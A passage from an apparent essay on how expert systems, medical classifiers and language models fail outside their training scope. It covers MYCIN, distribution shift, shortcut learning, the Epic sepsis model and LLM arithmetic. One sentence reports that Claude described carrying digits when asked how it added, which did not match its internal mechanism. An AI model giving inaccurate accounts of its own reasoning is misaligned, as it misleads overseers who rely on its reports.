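| Major refinements to the program's knowledge | Somewhat under 40% |
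| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| New tasks, such as planning cables and floor layout | About 15% |

Only about half of the new rules widened R1's scope, and the rest refined what it already did, so much of the growth went into making the program reliable at something like its original job. R1 gained roughly one rule per person per week, although the 50 person-years covered all the work needed to turn a prototype into a product.

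By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97% of the orders for VAX-11 computers. Bobrow and colleagues report that it was faster and more accurate than the previous method. Customers paid only after their machines were working, so a missing part could delay payment for a long time. Maintenance was still expensive, but Bobrow and colleagues considered it well worth the cost. The 97% is the share of orders that XCON handled, and they do not give the share it got completely right.

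Digital had two advantages that a hospital lacks. First, it designed the computers, so it could know in advance when a new model would take XCON outside its scope, whereas a hospital can't choose which diseases its patients bring. Second, mistakes tended to show up because someone had to build each machine and get it running. A team sorted the reported problems by cause, such as a wrong part description or an incomplete rule, and a named person handled each type. In a hospital, a patient may die despite getting the right antibiotic, so a death doesn't necessarily point to a missing rule.

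Medical programs were slow to extend too. Buchanan quotes an estimate that the knowledge base of one expert system grew by about two rules a week once its makers had found and corrected the errors. He concluded that an expert system could cover only a narrow slice of a subject. The main exception was INTERNIST, which covered about 500 diseases, or about 30% of internal medicine. Building it took a specialist more than ten years of full-time work, with help from colleagues and students, and it achieved this breadth with fairly shallow links between diseases and their signs. In the Cyc project, Lenat tried instead to write down the general knowledge that all such programs lacked.

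### Whether a knowledgeable user is enough

McCarthy asked experts in the field whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for use on their own computers. Some approved, provided there was a way to keep it up to date with new tests, drugs and discoveries. Others thought it was usable only as an experiment, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that this objection came partly from programmers' habit of regarding their users as idiots. In the cholera case, he expected the physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to do it.

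This defence is plausible for cholera, because a physician can need help choosing an antibiotic and still know that a patient with severe diarrhoea needs fluids. But in that case the physician's knowledge of the disease protects the patient. Knowing the program's limits matters mainly to someone who doesn't know what the treatment lacks. A manual stating that MYCIN covers only blood infections and meningitis could be enough for that person, if it prompted them to consult another source before acting.

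Relying on physicians to check MYCIN's advice works least well for those it was most likely to help. Yu and colleagues thought the system could be valuable to physicians with limited experience of particular infections, but these physicians are also less likely to notice when its advice leaves something out.

MYCIN's explanations helped physicians catch only some of its errors. A physician who typed "WHY" in response to a question saw the rule that had prompted it, and could ask at the end why the program had rejected a particular organism. Physicians could therefore read a bad rule and disagree with it, but the explanations could not expose missing rules in the same way, and MYCIN had no rules about fluids.

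The infant's doctors did not rely on MYCIN, and they treated an infection outside its scope. Shortliffe still added an explanation to the printout because he was concerned that, without one, the printout might raise more questions than it answered. He could identify the missing knowledge because he had helped create the program. MYCIN's makers originally intended to test it on hospital wards, but *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that they never did, so no ward trial shows how often other physicians would have noticed such a gap.

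## How a model trained for one task fails

MYCIN's developers could list the infections its rules covered because they wrote those rules. Developers who train a model have no such list, because the model's designed scope depends on the examples they collected. They may not know everything those examples have in common, such as being recorded with the same make of scanner or at the same time of day.

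### What training and testing measure

A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) might be trained to decide whether a photograph from a road camera shows a pedestrian. Training lowers its average error over the example photographs. If nine in ten of them were taken in daytime and the rest at night, cutting the daytime error by one point lowers the average as much as cutting the night-time error by nine. If none were taken at night, night-time errors don't affect the average, so training does not favour a model that works in the dark over one that fails.

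The usual test also does not measure how a model performs outside its training distribution. Developers set aside a random sample of their examples before training and score the model on them afterwards. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good score on these held-out examples as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution.

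Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained two copies of the same small language model on different examples to isolate the effect of the training data. One copy learned from prompts typical of the setting in which both were tested, and the other from prompts from an earlier period, another group of users or another place. A larger language model compared their answers, and on average the copy trained on outside data lost 73% of the comparisons. That figure doesn't show how much worse the losing answers were.

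### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift can change three things about the inputs and their right answers:

| What changes | What stays the same | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind of input occurs | The right answer for each input | Covariate shift |
| How often each answer is the right one | What the inputs with each answer look like | Label shift |
| The right answer for a given input | Possibly the inputs themselves | Concept shift |

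A change in the mix of inputs can lower a model's overall accuracy even when its accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. Suppose the road camera's classifier is right on 95% of daytime images and 60% of night images. On a mix of 90% day and 10% night images, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. If a customer installs it on a road where 70% of the images are taken at night, its accuracy falls to 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%.

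Developers can predict this fall in accuracy by reweighting old test results. Each result's weight is that kind of input's share of real use divided by its share of the test. Here a daytime image gets 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = ⅓ and a night image gets 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7. If the original test had 1,000 images, the classifier got 855 of the 900 daytime images and 60 of the 100 night images right. The weighted total is 855 × ⅓ + 60 × 7 = 705 out of 1,000, or 70.5%.

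Reweighting works only if any input that can occur in use also has some chance of occurring in the original data. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) call this condition overlap in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. With no night images in the test, the night weight would be 0.7 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and the developers would have only the 95% figure. A few night images would help little. Even with 100, the prediction of 70.5% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, because each night image counts seven times.

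The developers must also have recorded whatever changed. If nights on the new road are foggy and nobody recorded the weather in the old images, weighting by time of day will give too high a prediction. Lin and colleagues point out that language models have this problem even with information in the text, because a model's numerical representation of a text leaves some of that information out.

A change in how often each answer is right has its clearest effect on alarms. Suppose a test for a disease has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it correctly clears 90% of those who don't). Among 1,000 people, the results depend on how many are ill:

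| | 50% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | about 16% |

A clinic faces a similar change when a cholera outbreak is followed by a quiet year. Overall accuracy does not show the change, because the test is correct for 900 of the 1,000 people in both columns. At 2% prevalence, a program that never raised an alarm would be correct for 980.

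Reweighting works here too, and it needs only the new rate of disease. But it assumes that ill and healthy people are each as easy to recognise as before. If the clinic now sees patients earlier, with milder symptoms, the model's sensitivity may fall.

Reweighting old test results cannot correct for a change in the right answer. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patient records, including all 200 in a borderline group that it labels "sepsis". The hospital then adopts a stricter definition, under which none of those 200 patients has sepsis. The model is now right about 700 records, or 70%. In the old results, it scored 100% on the borderline group and 87.5% on the rest, so any weighted average of the two lies between 87.5% and 100%. Giving the borderline group more weight raises the predicted accuracy, although the model is now wrong about every record in that group. To measure the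 new accuracy, someone has to label records under the new definition. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would not help either, because the records look the same as before.

### A bound on the error in use

Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010) proved a general limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new setting, or domain:

error in use ≤ error in the training domain + distance between the domains + best joint error

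To find the distance, take two models of the same type and measure how often they disagree on inputs from each domain. The distance is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of models. The best joint error belongs to whichever single model has the lowest total error when its error rates in the two domains are added together. For a yes-or-no question the proof takes three steps, with B as the name of that best joint model:

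1. In use, the trained model can be wrong only where B is wrong or where the two disagree. Its error is therefore at most B's error in use plus their rate of disagreement in use.
2. By the definition of distance, they disagree in use at most as often as they do in the training domain, plus the distance.
3. In the training domain, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the trained model's error plus B's error.

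Adding these up gives the bound, since the best joint error is the sum of B's errors in the two domains. With a training-domain error of 5%, a distance of 10 points and a best joint error of 4%, the error in use is at most 19%. The best joint error accounts for changes in the right answer. If many inputs now have a different answer, no single model can do well in both domains.

In practice, developers can rarely compute the bound. The best joint error depends on correct answers for examples from the new domain, and anyone who had enough of those could measure the model's error directly. Computing the distance requires searching over every pair of models, which is not feasible for a large neural network. Such networks are also so flexible that some pair will usually separate the two domains almost perfectly. The distance is then close to its maximum of 1, so the bound does not rule out any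 error rate.

Lin and colleagues derive another bound, which allows for variables that a language model cannot observe. Developers can get two of its five quantities from the data, but have to assume plausible values for the other three. This bound is more usable, though its accuracy depends on those assumptions.

### Shortcuts

A model can also fail because it learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the wider world. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) called this shortcut learning. D'Amour and colleagues summarise the Geirhos paper as arguing that many models can do well on held-out examples, but only some of them solve the problem in the intended way.

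D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical markings, which doctors had drawn in ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The markings predicted cancer in the training images, but a lesion that no doctor has examined has none. Testing the model on held-out photographs could not expose the problem, because those photographs had the same markings. A model that ignored the ink would probably have scored lower on that test, since the doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show.

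Some of the shortcuts a model learns work at every hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, discuss pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. It could then do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. A test at a second hospital would not reveal this unless it measured accuracy separately for patients without tubes.

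### Models that tie on the usual test

The ink helps a model on the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues found that models can fail even without such help, because the training data often don't determine which of many models that do equally well on that test the developers will get. They call this underspecification.

A simple example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 (0.3 − 0.1), and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 (0.7 − 0.5), so both versions fit the early case counts equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, the first has about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second under 5%. A forecast based on early data therefore depends on arbitrary choices,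 such as the value of D from which the fitting procedure starts.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed that sets the starting numbers. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test poorly predicted its rank on the pixelated one, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not reliably have selected the most robust one.

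The result also held for a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Researchers trained ten copies of it, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on that camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

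The failures in these experiments have two causes, which need different remedies. If a shortcut raises the usual score, the developers need different data, such as photographs without ink. If several models tie on that score, the developers may already have a good one and can find it by testing under the conditions that matter. But a tie doesn't guarantee that any of them is good. Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, and people have used unusual play to beat Go programs far stronger than themselves.

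### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports mentioned possible pneumonia for 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

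A model's area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that it scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. The one trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH.

A third network, trained on both hospitals' images, scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. In the combined test, most comparisons are between a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it, and a network can get these right just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues showed that ranking the images by hospital alone gives a score of 0.861.

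A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image were also enough on their own to identify the hospital. A distance close to 1 between these hospitals would make Ben-David's bound useless, although the falls in AUC were modest.

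This shows that the network could have used the hospital as a shortcut, not that it did. To find out, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each site:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
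| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on cases from the hospitals it was trained on, and generally the lower it scored on cases from Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis, the two scores were almost the same. Because the researchers changed only these rates, this is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

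The Indiana scores are imprecise, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The original combined network scored 0.815 there, higher than either single-hospital network (0.725 and 0.756), so combining the data may have helped Indiana's patients. But someone who saw only the 0.931 would have expected the network to perform much better in Indiana than it did.

Training and testing at a single hospital would not rule out the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

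### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a medical record software company, built a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, when hundreds of US hospitals were already using it.

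Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 1,709 of the cases (67%) and raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total. It caught the other 843 cases, so about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the tool fell short of this partly because the developer and the hospital defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. The right answer for the same patient record could therefore differ between the two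 analyses. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. An order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so it can predict the diagnosis well while adding little to what the doctor knows.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more than 67% of the cases. It would also leave the AUC at 0.63, because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

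Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This is a real benefit, but the model flagged about 38 patients for each one. Michigan was also only one health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have known from Epic's or Michigan's figures where in that range its own result would fall.

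### How such models do now

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92:

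| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The same score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The alerts also show that real shifts rarely come one at a time. If the hospitals differed only in their rate of sepsis, MetroHealth's alerts would have been the least reliable. Michigan's were less reliable because the model falsely flagged 17% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that patients at large specialist hospitals have more complex conditions, and that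 sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive.

All four sites had retrained the model first, so the results don't show how it performs without retraining. The researchers also counted sepsis only in patients who eventually received antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so untreated cases are still missing. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

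Thresholds are also the weak point in a recent test of chest X-ray models. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One used the same design as Zech's. Its AUC, averaged over the findings that each pair of sites shared, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because panels of radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images more accurately.

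Yet at Stanford the same network detected only 0.8% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4% at NIH. It still ranked patients with oedema above those without it fairly well, with an AUC above 0.82. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even if a hospital's images all receive lower scores and hardly any patient passes the old threshold. A hospital that has enough labelled cases of its own can set a new threshold, which is much easier than training a new model.

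These failures mostly gave no warning. Developers often display a heatmap of the areas that influenced the model's answer, so that a doctor can notice when it relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues measured how much the heatmaps concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped to detect wrong answers. Adding this measure to the model's confidence never improved the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made detection worse for one of the networks.

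Larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Pathology foundation models learn from very large collections of tissue images and can serve as the basis for many diagnostic tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that the medical centre an image came from could be predicted from their internal representations more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on these models got the cancer wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 models, in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust.

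In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with older networks, testing them on images altered in eleven realistic ways and on cases chosen to differ from the training cases. The foundation models were consistently more robust, but increasing their size brought diminishing gains, and some medium-sized models matched or outperformed larger ones. A laboratory choosing between them would therefore learn more from testing them on its own slides than from comparing their parameter counts.

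## How a large language model fails

A chest X-ray network accepts only images, and Epic's sepsis model accepts only a fixed set of entries from a patient's record. These formats keep out most of the problems the systems can't handle. A large language model accepts any text, so users can give it almost any problem, including many its developers never considered. Arithmetic is a good test case for how it handles them, because the right answer is rarely in dispute and the model can be compared with a calculator, which has near-complete competence.

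### Why the edge is hard to find

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. To continue a text, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one of the likelier ones to the text and repeats the calculation. This basic procedure always produces another token and has no check like the one that made MYCIN stop at an unfamiliar organism. The model can write "I don't know", but only if its training has made those words likely at that point.

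Training also explains why wrong answers read so well. Almost every training text demonstrates grammar, and many show how people lay out a worked solution, but any particular long multiplication may not appear at all. A model can therefore learn to write a convincing solution well before it can reliably write a correct one.

Nobody writes down the full scope of a large language model, and its training data are too large for anyone to work it out afterwards. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is hard even to define a set of inputs that such a model has truly never met. The HP-15C calculator keeps ten digits whatever the numbers are, but users of a language model have to find its limit by trial, and they learn only a success rate. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got 55% and 59% of three-digit by three-digit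 multiplications right. Those were early versions, and current models do much better. But most such multiplications look about equally hard to a person, so a user of that GPT-4 could not have told which answers were wrong without working them out again.

### How models add

The school method of addition needs only 200 facts (the sum of every pair of digits, with and without a carried 1, or 10 × 10 × 2) and a rule to move one column to the left each time. They work for two numbers of any length. A language model could in principle learn this method. Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a trained model to find out how it produces its output, have looked at whether models do.

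*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of how language models do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that operate side by side instead of a single procedure. One rule might respond whenever the first number is in a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit. The model produces the right answer if the rules together favour it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that one mechanism in its model estimates the rough size of a sum while another works out the last digit.

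As a simplified example, a model might add 47 and 38 using two rules. One rule estimates the total at 82, and the other finds that 7 + 8 ends in 5. The nearest number to 82 that ends in 5 is 85, which is correct. If the estimate had been 79, the nearest would have been 75, which is wrong by ten. The estimate has to be within 5 of the true total, so it can be off by about 6% here, but by only 0.06% for 4738 + 3847, which is 8585. A model with just these two rules would nearly always get the longer sum wrong, and it would need more rules for the digits in between.

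A mixture like this can do well on short sums, which are common in ordinary text, and badly on long or unusual ones. Its mistakes are also hard to spot. The wrong answer 75 has the right last digit and roughly the right size, so it would pass the two quick checks most people know. Asking the model how it got the answer doesn't help much either. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, its answer described carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in writing. This did not match what the researchers had found inside the model.

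### Training a small model to add

To study how such behaviour develops, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only on arithmetic. Their standard model had about 10.6 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), compared with billions in commercial models. For addition, they gave it a million sums such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, one character at a time.

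In one version, the researchers wrote the answers backwards, so that 1740 became 0471. The model then had to produce the units digit first, as a pupil does, and could use it to work out the carry. It took much longer to learn with the reversed answers, although Zhong (2026), one of the researchers, explains in the blog post *shattered compositionality* that this format should have been easier. In both versions, the model learned the thousands digit first, followed by the hundreds, tens and units.

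Knowing one of the four numbers helps predict the thousands digit of their total, but not the units digit. A number in the 900s makes a large total more likely than a number below 100 does. But if one number ends in 7, the total is still equally likely to end in any digit from 0 to 9, because the other three endings are random. Training proceeds by small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, which is probably why the model learns to predict the thousands digit first.

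The higher digits then make the lower ones easier to learn, because they contain information about what each column carries to the next. If a column carries nothing, its digits must add up to less than 10, so a 9 among them means that the answer also has a 9 there. Zhao and colleagues measured these statistical links during training and found that the model began to reproduce each one at about the time its errors on the corresponding digit fell.

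The researchers tested the explanation by replacing the thousands digit in the reversed answers with a random one. After 400,000 training steps, the model still got most of the other digits wrong about 90% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The random digits might have disrupted training in some other way, so the researchers also tried leaving the digit correct but not counting the model's errors on it. The error rate on the lower digits stayed near 90%. This is good evidence that, in the reversed format, the model could not learn the lower digits without learning the higher ones.

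A half-trained model also made different mistakes from a pupil. A pupil who forgets to carry is off by exactly 10 or 100, whereas the model's answers formed a bell curve around the correct total, and the curve narrowed as training continued. Zhong compares this to an approximation algorithm and concludes that transformers do not learn rules unless they are trained on carefully designed reasoning data.

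An odd route to an answer is not itself a failure, however, and Zhong acknowledges that the errors fall to about zero with enough training. The finished addition models were also fairly robust. Zhao and colleagues tested them on sums in which every column carries as much as possible, on numbers that differ only in the last digit, and on totals within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. The accuracy of the model for four numbers fell only slightly, from above 97% on ordinary sums to between 95.2% and 97.1% on these.

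### A perfect score, then less than 10%

Accuracy fell much more sharply on a sorting task. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to put four numbers in ascending order, drawing each number at random from 0 to 9999. The model soon reached perfect accuracy on examples drawn in the same way, but it correctly sorted fewer than 10% of sets with one number of each length, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920.

The random draw accounts for this. Of the numbers from 0 to 9999, 90% have four digits, 9% have three, 0.9% have two and 0.1% have one. The four lengths can come in 24 orders, so the chance of drawing one number of each length is 24 × 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.009 × 0.001, or about 1 in 57,000. A training set of 100,000 examples would contain about two such cases. A test set of a few thousand would probably contain none, so the model could fail on every such case and still get a perfect score.

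With the road camera, a careful buyer could at least ask about night images. But the sorting model's limit came from a property of the data that few people would think to mention. Most people would describe the model's scope as "any four numbers from 0 to 9999", which includes 15, 4, 5303 and 920.

Zhao and colleagues largely avoided the problem by changing the training data so that half the numbers had three digits and more of them were close together. The resulting model, which they trained only on three-digit and four-digit numbers, made errors in 1.7% of ordinary tests. Some were errors that people seldom make. Given 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999, it could swap the last digits of the middle two and return 1000, 6582, 6689 and 9999. A user who checked only that the output was in ascending order would not notice that two of the numbers were missing from the original list.

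The researchers attribute this to interference between separate skills, because the model learns to order the digit positions at about the same time. In the example, 6589 comes first when ordered by the hundreds digit but second when ordered by the units digit. This type of error occurred in 6.6% of tests with such a conflict and in 3.6% of tests where the two positions agreed. It disappeared when the two middle numbers had different tens digits. A tester who didn't know how the model had learned would be unlikely to look for such a strange condition in a sorting error.

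### Improbable text

Even when researchers can't identify the gaps in a large language model's training data, they can test whether its accuracy depends on how probable a text is, meaning the probability that a model trained on ordinary writing would assign to it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for any message, but GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was probable English text and 13% of the time when it was improbable. A tendency to produce probable text helps a model when the right answer is probable, but otherwise pulls it towards a wrong one.

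These figures are now dated, because GPT-4 usually started its answer straight away, while later reasoning models first write out a long series of intermediate steps. In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better overall, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the text was.

A misspelt question is also improbable text, although most readers would understand it easily. Suresh and colleagues used misspellings to test a model on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. They needed a model whose limits they knew, so they trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple stories written by GPT-4 with almost no typing errors. They then changed one character in a growing share of the words.

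To see the effect inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something a person could name, such as a topic. Misspelt text activated more features than clean text. The number rose almost in a straight line with the share of misspelt words, without a clear threshold, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had an error.

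The accuracy of larger models changed less evenly. The researchers misspelt 5% of the words in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects:

| Model | Clean questions | 5% of words misspelt | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 4.8 |

With 75% of the words misspelt, GPT-4o mini scored 68.8%, only about 6 points lower than with 5% misspelt. More than half of its loss came from the first few errors. This is the steep drop just past the edge that Lenat and Feigenbaum described, but the model was still far from completely incompetent. GPT-5-thinking-nano lost almost 5 points even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the misspellings.

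Some of this loss may not be brittleness. A changed character can turn one name or technical term into another, and then a person might get the question wrong too. Scores also fell somewhat less on a version of the exam designed to exclude questions the models might have memorised.

It is also unclear how much the extra features matter. Suresh and colleagues counted them in Llama as well, and found more of them as the misspellings increased and the score fell, but they could not look inside OpenAI's models. They also trained Llama so that faulty speech transcripts activated its features in much the same way as clean text. Llama then answered 58.3% of questions about the transcripts exactly, up from 49.5%. But its score on clean text also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap narrowed by only about one percentage point. Most of the gain seems to have come from Llama getting better at the task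 in general.

### Long problems

A model can also fail because a problem has many steps, even if it handles each kind of step well. If it gets a step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance falls quickly as problems get longer, but it also improves quickly as the error rate comes down:

| Steps right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
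|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can solve problems ten times as long at the same success rate. A small improvement on short tests may therefore mean a large increase in the length of problem the model can solve.

A model's errors are often not independent. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of its problems and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half. It gets 99% of all steps right on average, but its chance of completing a 100-step problem without a mistake is ½ + ½ × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 57%. The 37% figure, which assumes independent errors (0.99¹⁰⁰), is too low here because the errors are concentrated in certain problems.

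A model that checks its work can also correct an error before it affects later steps. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes and never spoils a correct step, its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 90% of 100-step problems. But the check may rely on the same partial rules that caused the mistake. If the model can't recognise half of its mistakes for this reason, its error rate is still 0.5% even if it corrects all the others, and it completes only 61% of the problems. Checking a sum by a different method, such as subtraction, is therefore likely to catch more mistakes than adding the numbers again.

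Zhao and colleagues tested ten language models on lengthened versions of 50 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. They wrote templates that add one to six clauses to each question. In a question about a man who sells DVDs, for example, each new clause adds another group of customers and the number of DVDs each of them buys. All ten models became less accurate as the number of clauses grew. The researchers treat this as qualitative evidence and chart the declines without stating their average size.

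Some of the errors looked like the sorting model's. One model correctly listed nine amounts that add up to 592, then counted one of the 48s an extra time and gave 640. Another correctly worked out and wrote down that a farm produced 100 kilograms of guavas, but left them out when it totalled the fruit.

But the longer problems are also harder. If each clause adds one multiplication and one addition, six clauses add 12 steps. At 99% reliability per step, that alone would reduce a score of 90% to about 80%. Some of the longer questions also had much larger numbers. The short version of one question asks how many sheep three owners have, and the answer is 260. The longer version adds six owners, each linked to the next by a multiplication, and the answer is 327,720. A person working without paper would also do worse on the longer version.

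*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) found a similar pattern with its own versions of GSM8K questions. As the number of clauses rose, average accuracy fell and scores varied more from one set of questions to another. For someone relying on a model, this greater variation makes a single test a less reliable guide to future performance.

### How current the tested models were

The ten models in the word-problem test were two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2, four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, two models from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. Three of them had special training in mathematics, and their accuracy fell as well. But all ten came out in 2024 and were small even then, the largest having about 9 billion parameters. They are far behind the strongest models of late 2026 in mathematics.

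*Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (Gangwar, Bhat and Kani, 2025) reports that large models excel at grade-school mathematics, while smaller ones have trouble with the calculations themselves. A test of small models on long sums may therefore measure a weakness that larger models have mostly lost.

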